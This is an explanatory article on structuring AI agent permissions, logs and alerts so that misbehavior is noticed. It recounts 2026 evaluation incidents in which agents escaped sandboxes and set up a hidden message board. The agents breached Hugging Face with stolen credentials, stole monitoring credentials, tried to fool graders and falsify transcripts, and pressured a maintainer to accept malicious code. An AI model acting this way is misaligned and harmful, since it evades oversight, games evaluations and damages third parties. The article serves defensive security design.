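# Designing AI agent permissions so that misbehavior sets off alerts

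## What it means for an agent's misbehavior to be conspicuous

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or a company's software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a person states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another until it has finished. Companies and AI laboratories now run agents inside their own systems, where those tools reach real source code, customer records and payments. An agent with this access can do serious damage, and no training method yet rules that out. Security engineers therefore also try to arrange what the agent can access so that its misbehavior is conspicuous, meaning that every route to serious harm includes a step that leaves a record, stands out from ordinary work and brings a response in time.

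Suppose a software company lets a coding agent edit a repository, the shared store of a program's source code and past versions, but does not let it deploy new versions to customers. Human engineers decide when to deploy. The harm to worry about is bad code reaching customers.

### How an agent gets its access

A permission is a right to perform a given operation on a given resource. "Edit files in this repository" is one permission and "deploy this program" is another. A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity and carries its permissions. When the coding agent saves a change, the software around the model sends a token with the request. The server that holds the repository checks the token before accepting the change, so anyone who steals the token gets its permissions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and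 colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the standards that could govern these requests and checks. The best established is OAuth, which also lets a user delegate part of their own access to an agent.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, call the holder of permissions a principal and define it as the unit of accountability. So if a coding agent works under an engineer's login, the deployment log names the engineer, and nobody can tell from it that an agent was responsible.

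The code-hosting company GitHub sells an agent close to this pattern. According to GitHub's *Application card*, its Copilot cloud agent can reach only the repository it is working in, and can upload changes only to a single branch, a side copy of the code, not directly to the main copy. It receives only those of the organization's stored keys that someone has deliberately put in its environment. Each batch of changes carries a digital signature and a link to the log of the session that produced it.

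### Why an agent may misbehave

The most mundane cause of misbehavior is error. Instructions are often vague, and models fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions, which the agent then acts on.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that an agent reads while working, so that the model follows them as though they came from its user. The coding agent, for example, reads bug reports written by strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a flat rule against outside instructions would not work, because an agent has to learn how to use a tool from its documentation and may rightly widen a task when it finds that one issue depends on another. They distinguish an attack from a useful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, but current agents have poor means of establishing the text's source.

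An agent may also take actions nobody authorized in order to complete its task. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, a coding agent told to get a fix to customers by tonight, but without permission to deploy it, might look for another way to release it. AI laboratories encountered real cases of this behavior in 2026.

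All these causes look much alike to the person setting permissions, because a deployment uses the same permission and leaves the same line in the log whatever the cause. They differ in how likely the misbehavior is to be hidden. An honest mistake is usually easy to see, but an attacker steering an agent has good reason to hide, and the agencies add that some AI systems have themselves given false information or hidden their intentions. A design that works only against honest mistakes is therefore too weak.

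### From a small permission to a large harm

The standard defense is least privilege, the rule that a program or person should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder worded it. They gave two main reasons for it. A program with few privileges does little damage when it goes wrong, and if someone misuses a privilege, there are few programs to check.

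Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because their job changes from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a certain issue on GitLab, a code-hosting site. The right permissions are easy to specify, since the agent only needs to open that page and write in that comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by then it has read text from strangers, which could distort any automatic guess at what it needs. Booth and colleagues raise the open question of how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. In practice, many agents will have somewhat more permissions than they need, and other defenses will have to guard against misuse of the excess.

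Even an agent with tightly limited permissions can gain permissions beyond those granted or intended, which is called privilege escalation. Many repositories contain workflows, scripts that run automatically when the code changes, and a workflow may hold credentials that the agent lacks. An agent allowed to edit code may therefore become able to deploy it, though nobody decided that it should. GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* warns that if workflows run without a person's approval, unreviewed code from the agent may gain write access to the repository or reach its stored secrets.

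Lateral movement means moving from one system or account to neighboring ones. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an intruder takes over a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, then moves to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. The support agent did not need billing access for this to work, because the company had isolated the agents poorly from one another.

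An attack chain is the ordered series of steps by which an intruder, human or AI, gets from first access to harm. A diagram of all the known chains through a system is called an attack graph. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the defense company Lockheed Martin, popularized the idea of an attack chain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). The paper divides an intrusion into seven phases: researching the target, preparing a malicious file, delivering it, exploiting a weakness, installing a foothold, establishing remote control, and acting on the intruder's objectives. The intruder has to complete all seven, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

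They also matched each phase with defensive measures, sorted by whether the measure detects, denies, disrupts, degrades, deceives or destroys. For the last phase, action on objectives, they listed an audit log (a record of who did what and when) under "detect", a decoy system under "deceive", and nothing under "deny".

An agent starts near the end of the intrusion kill chain because the company has already given it a login, a place to run and a task. An outsider who uses prompt injection still has to deliver the text, but an agent that errs or overreaches doesn't have to break in. It skips most of the phases in which Hutchins and colleagues hoped to stop an intruder, so the company has to catch it by monitoring its actions.

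### Three conditions

Take every sequence of actions by which the agent could reach serious harm. The aim is that each one contains at least one step for which all of the following hold:

1. The step leaves a record where the agent cannot alter it.
2. The step is rare in legitimate work.
3. Someone or something responds before the harm happens.

The telltale step may differ between sequences, but each sequence must have a single step that meets all the conditions. A sequence goes unnoticed if none of its unusual steps are logged, even if its ordinary steps are. For the response to be timely, *t* + *d* must be less than *T*, where *t* is the time of the step, *d* is the delay from the step to an effective stop, and *T* is the time of the harm.

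The need for a protected record goes back to an objection that Saltzer and Schroeder raised in 1975 to the general idea, which they called "compromise recording". Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get in easily but has to wreck the cabinet, so the next legitimate user sees the damage. They thought the idea was hard to apply to computers, where a clever attacker can undo both the damage and any record of it stored inside the machine. Current advice addresses this problem by moving the record elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs, and GitHub advises customers to stream the events of agent sessions to a separate monitoring system. These measures limit who can erase the record, but ensuring that it is complete is harder, and Booth and colleagues still list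 tamper-proof, verifiable logging of agents' actions among their open questions.

Even a complete and accurate log is little help in catching misbehavior that looks like ordinary work. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, because the agent routinely approves payments. The logs accurately record actions that look legitimate, and the company finds out late.

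An agent's permissions determine how rare an action is. The coding agent never deploys, so a single request to deploy under its identity is reason enough to look. If it deployed forty times a day, one more deployment would not stand out. Least privilege is usually defended as a way to limit damage, but it also makes misconduct easier to notice, because the less an agent legitimately does, the more of its possible misconduct is out of the ordinary.

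Some steps that otherwise look ideal for triggering an alert come too late. An alert on the deployment itself reaches the company when the bad code is already running. That may be soon enough if the code merely displays a wrong price and an engineer can restore the old version within a minute, but not if it sends customer records to a stranger in its first second. In that case, the company needs an alert on an earlier step that reveals the misbehavior, or it must hold every deployment until someone has checked it. The agencies also warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, so the responder may have to be a program that pauses the agent automatically. In a separate notice from July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate lists logging, alerts for anomalous or unauthorized behavior, and mechanisms to halt an agent. These are roughly the measures that these conditions require, though having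 them does not guarantee that they cover every way an agent could cause harm.

### Prevention and conspicuousness

An agent's misbehavior is conspicuous when the agent can still carry it out but doing so reliably draws attention. Prevention makes the misbehavior impossible, as when a server refuses a coding agent's request to deploy because the agent's token lacks that permission. A line in the agent's instructions telling it never to deploy neither blocks a deployment nor ensures that anyone notices one. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even if a guard correctly denied 99 percent of unauthorized requests, an attacker could exploit the other 1 percent. They doubt that anyone can build provable defenses on a model alone, and look to deterministic components outside it.

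If a job never needs a certain step, blocking that step is plainly better than alerting on it, since a block works even when nobody is reading the alerts. But prevention is never complete. Saltzer and Schroeder called the absence of all unauthorized use a "negative kind of requirement". To prove it, a designer has to show that they have anticipated every possible threat. They reported that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all ended with users getting information they weren't authorized to see.

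Prevention also slows work down, so people sometimes turn it off. By default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on its coding agent's proposed changes until a person approves them. In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that administrators could turn this approval off, because waiting for it slows testing. This is reasonable for some repositories, but without the approval step, only a record of what happened and a quick response can limit the harm if a workflow does something dangerous.

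Relying on conspicuousness alone would be worse, because it leaves everything to the responder, who will be overwhelmed if the agent can do anything. Blocking most of the dangerous steps leaves a few to watch closely. Blocked attempts are also useful evidence, since an agent that keeps requesting a permission it lacks is faulty, has been hijacked or was given a badly written task. The two approaches also fail differently. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a mechanism that grants access only by explicit permission tends to refuse too much when it is set up wrongly, and people notice that quickly. A mistaken grant can go unnoticed for as long as nobody abuses it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies to agents the older principle of defense in depth, in which later layers counter or detect whatever gets past the earlier ones.

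### The intruder's dilemma

*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) argues that intruders face a dilemma because the defender needs to detect only one sign of their presence to start a response. This reverses the defender's dilemma, a long-standing complaint among security specialists that the defender has to protect every machine while the intruder needs only one weak one. The further an intrusion spreads, the more signs it leaves. Bejtlich's follow-up post on his TaoSecurity blog, *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), adds that intruders generally cannot hide perfectly and forever, but that it is equally unrealistic to expect defenders to know enough about intruders to leave detection to automated systems.

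Suppose a harmful chain has ten steps, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of raising an alert that someone acts on. The chance of completing all ten without such an alert is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, which shows the appeal of the intruder's dilemma. But if each step resembles what the agent does all day, the chance per step is close to zero, and ten steps give the defender little more chance of catching the agent than one. Independence is doubtful too, since a gap in the logging can hide all ten steps. The intruder's dilemma thus tacitly assumes that some step in the chain is both watched and unusual. Bejtlich conceded much of this, writing that detection depends on how much the defender can see, which is often outside the security team's control, and that the real challenge is knowing where, when and for what to look.

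Another of his reassurances applies less well to AI agents. He granted that an intruder who stays briefly and takes little is harder to detect, but he counted both the short stay and the small haul as good for the defense. That was reasonable when intruders were people typing at a keyboard. An agent can take many steps in a few minutes, so it can do a lot even in a short episode.

For the coding agent, the assumption holds on only some routes. A request for the deployment credential is easy to log and has no place in the agent's job. But suppose the agent writes a change with a serious flaw, by mistake or otherwise. The engineer's review is the only safeguard on this route, and the engineer misses the flaw and approves the change. The company then deploys it on the usual schedule. Every step is recorded and ordinary, so an alert that looks for unusual use of permissions would not fire.

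## What alerts showed in the 2026 laboratory incidents

In July and August 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had broken into outsiders' systems, or tried to, during cybersecurity evaluations. These are hacking exercises that developers use to measure what a model could do if misused. None of the three organizations had set out to test its alerts, but their accounts show which steps somebody noticed and what happened next, sometimes to the minute.

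### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI ran its evaluations in sandboxes (isolated environments) that had no direct internet connection. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internally hosted package server that could download software from outside. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that, by design, many workloads shared one credential for this server. So OpenAI could not tell from the credential alone which agent had made a request.

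An agent wrote a file to the server on April 20, the earliest such case OpenAI has found. On May 12, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. More notes followed, and agents came to use the server as a message board. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work separately, but the shared credential let them write to the server, so they could communicate without breaking into anything.

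By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. But OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the next serious problem, almost six weeks later, did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

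On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network entry points to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that the agents were attempting. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the sweep probably looked harmless once it had been traced to an evaluation where hacking was expected.

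The agents kept their administrator access for another week. Late on July 4, their traffic overloaded the server and it went down. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorized account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials the same day. By July 6, they had rebuilt the server, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

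Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly, and the agent then got out through the package server. A blocked connection like this is a useful warning, but OpenAI's published timeline lists no alert for it.

The agents were looking for help with tasks they could not solve, and some reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the answers. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between July 11 and 13, agents used such credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on 41 of the platform's production workers and download four private code repositories.

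OpenAI learned of this only through a different intrusion. On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, its monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related calls (requests about accounts and their permissions) from roles associated with the package server. By then, agents were moving through OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, contacted Hugging Face and realized that both companies were probably investigating the same incident.

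The July 19 alert came six days too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI still had time to protect its own systems. At 14:43, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud-hosted secrets management service, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They gained control of an underlying machine at 15:59. A response within two and a half hours would have prevented both, but OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

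### Hugging Face's detection

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security data, and that a correlation between several signals revealed the compromise. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. At that point, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it.

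*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the company's later technical timeline, reports that several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during the attack, but that the company's systems did not give them high enough priority or connect them in time. This is compatible with the company's earlier account if the correlation worked but came late. The agents first extracted confidential data from a production machine early on July 11 and took their last action about 58 hours later, on July 13 at 14:14 UTC, after the security team had cut off network access.

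Much of that time fell on a weekend. noze counts roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including preparation elsewhere, with 7,677 of them on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI notes that the agents also tried various other exploits that failed. Failed attempts can reveal an intruder, but a large number of them can also make the successful attempts harder to spot.

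The agents entered with real users' credentials, and the permissions attached to them made the agents harder to distinguish from legitimate users. noze recounts that late on July 11, one stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several internal clusters because someone had long before assigned an account to the wrong group. Since the account was valid, the permission checks did not refuse them, and any alert had to come from what they did with it.

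### The independent investigation

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

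The investigators also found that an agent could post to the new message board with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, even after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential. To prevent this with tighter permissions, OpenAI would have had to interfere with a function that the agents legitimately needed or give each agent a separate server. An alert might have been more practical, because fifty agents sent over a thousand messages within a few hours, which is odd for programs meant only to install software.

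The agents also tampered with their own records. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were false in places, always on a small scale. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile fully. The stored logs may have been intact while some entries misdescribed what the agent had done. If so, protecting a log from later changes would not have been enough.

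Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small share of the relevant activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

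The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not examine OpenAI's response or check its account of its own investigation. Public information about the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19, including why two of them failed to end the problem, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which handled them. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was also advising OpenAI as part of the response.

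### The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar incident two weeks later. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs, between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

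In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that the outcome depended more on vigilant people than on any technical barrier.

The agents did not break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. They had permission to connect to public websites, so a connection to GitHub, which hosted the project, was not unusual. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring instead flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated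 the machines involved.

This was a much faster response than OpenAI's. The team knew the evaluation, could see from the transcript what the agent was doing, and had the authority to stop it. But the first unsanctioned actions happened up to three days earlier, and the alert would not have fired if the agent had done the same things over an ordinary connection. Staff found the other cases afterwards by going through all the runs with automated scans and expert review. AISI says that monitoring the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner, and it is now introducing such monitoring.

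### Anthropic's review of old transcripts

No alert revealed Anthropic's incidents. The company found them after OpenAI's disclosure, when it searched the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest from April, a model gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting one organization. All three took place in test environments connected with Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding had left the connection open.

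Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and found the three incidents by the next day. It reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In the worst incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The transcripts recorded this, but nobody was watching for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts, after the runs ended. Anthropic has since added a classifier that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person.

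There may also be little time to respond. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before the registry's own security systems removed it about an hour later. An hour was quick enough for AISI because its agents had failed to get their code accepted, but it was too slow to protect those 15 systems.

### Permission, record, alert and response

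The table lists the main points at which someone or something noticed the agents' behavior, together with what the agents had permission to do.

| When (2026) | What the agents did | Did they have permission? | Who or what noticed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Left notes on OpenAI's package server and reached the internet | For the notes, but not the internet access | An internal team | Leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know of the message board |
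| June 27 | Swept ports in OpenAI's research network | Unclear | Monitoring tool | Staff investigated, but the evaluation continued |
| July 5 | Had taken over and overloaded the package server | No | Monitoring, after an outage | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Entered Hugging Face's systems | No | Hugging Face's automated triage | Hugging Face cut off access |
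| July 19 | Made unusual identity-related calls at OpenAI | No | Monitoring tool | OpenAI stopped the evaluation |
| July 28 | Sent data from AISI through an anonymity network | For internet access, but not attacks on outsiders | General security monitoring | AISI ended all runs within an hour |
| From April | Entered three organizations from third-party tests | No, but a misconfiguration left the internet open | Anthropic's review in July | Anthropic stopped cyber evaluations |

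The organizations had records of the incidents, but nearly all of this evidence became useful only after someone had a reason to read it. OpenAI could reconstruct events back to April, Hugging Face had its log of the attack, and AISI and Anthropic had transcripts. The falsified passages call for caution about details, but they did not hide the incidents.

Some of the recorded steps were unusual enough to have served as a warning. The agents were supposed to fetch packages from the server, not leave files on it, and the first known file appeared 82 days before the attack on Hugging Face. An alert on such files might have exposed the message board at its start. But if ordinary installation also writes to the server often, the alert would have fired so frequently that it soon lost its value.

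Even a good alert would have needed a better response than the one on June 27. Bejtlich's intruder's dilemma depends on defenders responding to a single sign, and OpenAI had at least three before the attack on Hugging Face, from two alerts and an internal team. Its staff followed up on both alerts. In June, they correctly identified the source of the alert but took that as a reason to let the activity continue. In July, they repaired the server without realizing that agents were cooperating across evaluations, so they restarted the same kind of evaluation with agents that would look for another route. Someone who knew of both the May observation and the June alert might have judged the July outage differently. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

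OpenAI also had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of these monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because agents wrote openly about attacking a third party without authorization. However, OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and improving the monitors for the same kinds of behavior, so it probably overstates how well the monitors would have done at the time. A page would also have helped only if someone then stopped the evaluation, and no one did after the June alert. OpenAI has since restricted its research network, added tripwires and automated probers, and set rules for when responders must pause an activity.

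### What the incidents cannot show about ordinary deployments

All three organizations had turned off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities. Companies seldom create these conditions for their own staff or customers. In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the software and instructions from its consumer product, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. These results are preliminary and come from the company's own tests, but they are a good reason not to assume that ordinary agents would behave like those in the incidents.

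The tasks encouraged misbehavior too. They called for hacking, and some had no honest solution. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. AISI found that faulty instructions had led some of its agents to believe, wrongly, that they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, though others misbehaved with correct instructions.

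The published counts are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday work, such as coding or billing for a company. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8 percent of its runs, while Anthropic found unauthorized access in about 0.004 percent. Most of this gap could come from differences in what they tested and counted. AISI gave its agents open internet access and counted any action beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic searched a large collection of runs for break-ins at real organizations.

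These cases also do not show how often alerts miss misbehavior. AISI investigated because an alert fired, and Anthropic investigated because another company had disclosed an incident. Similar incidents that nobody noticed would be missing from the public record. Judging the staff who let the evaluation continue on June 27 would also require knowing how many harmless port sweeps the same tool had reported in the weeks before.

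Some misconduct might be easier to notice in ordinary deployments than in evaluations. A port sweep is almost expected from an agent in a hacking exercise but would look very strange from a billing agent. But staff may hesitate longer over a doubtful alert in an ordinary deployment, because stopping a billing agent may delay a company's invoices, whereas a laboratory that stops an evaluation loses some research time.

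## Permission structures for agents

Permissions can make an agent's unusual actions show up in logs. If a billing agent has no permission to connect to other machines but sweeps the network for open ports, a firewall refuses each attempt and can log the agent's identity, the time and the destination. Nobody has to judge whether the attempts looked unusual, because whoever set the permissions already decided that such connections were outside the agent's job.

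A refusal is a useful sign of misbehavior only if the agent's permissions fit its job. If the permissions are too broad, the system approves a misbehaving agent's requests and logs them as ordinary actions. If they are too narrow, legitimate work is refused so often that a single refusal is weak evidence of misbehavior. A fair test of a permission system therefore has to count the legitimate requests it refuses as well as the harmful ones.

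Many agents start with permissions that are far too broad. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent by default runs as a single principal that can call any tool at any time. Instead of restricting these permissions, companies often write limits into the agent's instructions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study of such instruction files in which 84 to 96 percent of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software. When an agent breaks one of those rules, the software doesn't block it, so there is no refusal to log.

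Some designs deliberately avoid having to refuse an agent's requests. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system of agents for scientific work. The system removes unavailable tools from the list that the model sees, because a model otherwise wastes turns finding out that they don't work. This is sensible for efficiency, but an agent seldom asks for a tool it has never seen, so the operator loses refused requests as a possible sign that something has gone wrong.

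### Four models of access control

Access control determines whether a request succeeds. Engineers have several standard models for writing its rules. The table gives an example of each for the coding agent that is allowed to edit a repository but not deploy from it.

| Model | What decides a request | Example policy |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The role of the requester | Coding agents may edit the web-shop repository. |
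| Attribute-based | Facts about the requester, resource, action and circumstances | An agent may edit a file if the file belongs to the project named in its task. |
| Mandatory | Central rules, usually about labels, that users and programs cannot relax | No agent that has read text from outside the company may change a workflow file. |
| Capability | Possession of an unforgeable token for one resource | The holder of this token may add changes to the branch "fix-212" until 6 p.m. |

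*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, found that none of these models fits agents well by itself. Roles are easy to manage but coarse. A "support assistant" role includes permissions that ought to vary with the customer, the ticket and the sensitivity of the data, so a hijacked support agent can do a lot of damage without having a single request refused.

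Attributes allow finer rules, but they must come from a reliable source. If the model making a request also supplies the purpose of that request, the check depends on the model it is supposed to control. Mandatory rules avoid this problem by using labels set in advance, and they can track information as it moves between tools. However, someone still has to label every tool and data source correctly.

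Capabilities suit delegation because a holder can pass on a weaker token than its own. In the strictest version, a program has no permissions apart from the tokens it holds, so nobody can trick it into using an unrelated permission. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this from end to end. Such a system would also produce fewer refusals that could trigger alerts, since an agent with no token for the payment system cannot send it a request. Losing those alerts is worthwhile where the tokens prevent the harm. The review recommends combining the models.

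### Five levels of least privilege

The same review distinguishes five levels at which a company can apply least privilege to an agent. Suppose a support agent is handling a customer's refund request for a $40 order.

The tool inventory determines which tools are available to the agent. An agent that looks up orders and issues refunds, for example, doesn't need the payroll system. An inventory is the easiest limit to set, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can do with each tool on the list.

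Invocation rules determine whether the agent may call a tool at a given step, since a call that is right early in a task may be wrong later. For example, a refund tool might be blocked until the agent has found the order, and blocked again once the agent has paid the refund.

Argument rules restrict the values in a call, such as the amount, recipient, file, or web address. The company could limit refunds to the price of the order and to the card that paid for it. A request to refund $4,000 to another account would then fail, and the refusal would give responders a specific event to investigate. With an inventory alone, the same request would look like any other use of the refund tool.

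Data-level permissions control how much data a tool returns. To confirm a refund, for example, the agent may need the last four digits of a card but not the full number. Redacting the rest limits what the agent can leak, but it usually creates no event that could trigger an alert.

Delegation rules limit which permissions a sub-agent inherits. If the support agent asks a helper to summarize the customer's earlier messages, the helper should be able to read those messages but not pay refunds. Permissions that look harmless in each agent can also be harmful in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations before deployment, which is part of mapping routes through several systems.

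### One tool call through a policy gate

A policy gate is a component outside the agent that allows, refuses or holds each action under fixed rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one in detail. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, and the agent's model produces a call to the email-sending tool.

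1. The software around the model passes the call to the gate before anything reaches the email service. The call consists of a tool name and arguments, here the recipient and the text.
2. The gate selects the rules for that tool and puts any "forbid" rules ahead of the "allow" rules.
3. It inserts the actual arguments into each rule's conditions. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the matter.
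4. If no rule applies, the gate refuses the call. The current policy has no rule that allows sending email, so this call fails.
5. The gate returns an error message to the agent, which goes on to write the summary and post it to Slack. A rule allows that call because the recipient is the user.

The gate can also respond to a forbidden call by ending the run or asking the user what to do. By default, Progent returns the error message, which keeps the agent working but informs only the agent. The user might receive a good summary and never learn of the attempted leak. For people to notice the attempt, the company also has to record the refusal and send it to someone who can respond.

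Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's task before the agent has read anything untrusted. The model then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy allows only calls that the current one already allows. If it does, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. Injected text may mislead the model, but it cannot widen the agent's permissions unless the approver agrees. In Shi and colleagues' tests on office, banking, chat and travel tasks, only 6 percent of updates needed approval.

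A gate's position affects what it can check. In their review, Surapani and colleagues compare six positions: beside the model, in the software that coordinates the agent, around each tool, at a gateway in front of the servers, at the boundary of the sandbox, and inside the service that owns the resource. A gate near the model has the most information about the task, but some calls may reach a service without passing through it. A gate at the resource is harder to bypass but often can identify only the credential's holder. That was little help at OpenAI while many agents shared one credential. Surapani and colleagues therefore favor several layers of gates.

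Permissions are also hard to define for agents that use a browser, because a rule about mouse clicks means very little. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, which checks the messages the browser sends to websites. These messages show what the agent is trying to do, whatever it clicks on.

### Frameworks that leave arguments unchecked

Developers usually build agents with ready-made frameworks. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the independent security researcher Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of specific versions of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents work with the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic found that all three limited which tools an agent could use, but none checked by default whether the values in a tool call were authorized.

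The frameworks check that the requested tool exists and often that the arguments have the right form. An account number in the correct format passes even if the company has never agreed to pay that account. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and can use a key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplies. Security researchers call the result a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who has none.

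The audit also found that when a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns "not found" to the model and raises no security event. LangChain lets a company observe calls through add-on functions, but these aren't a mandatory check that can block a call.

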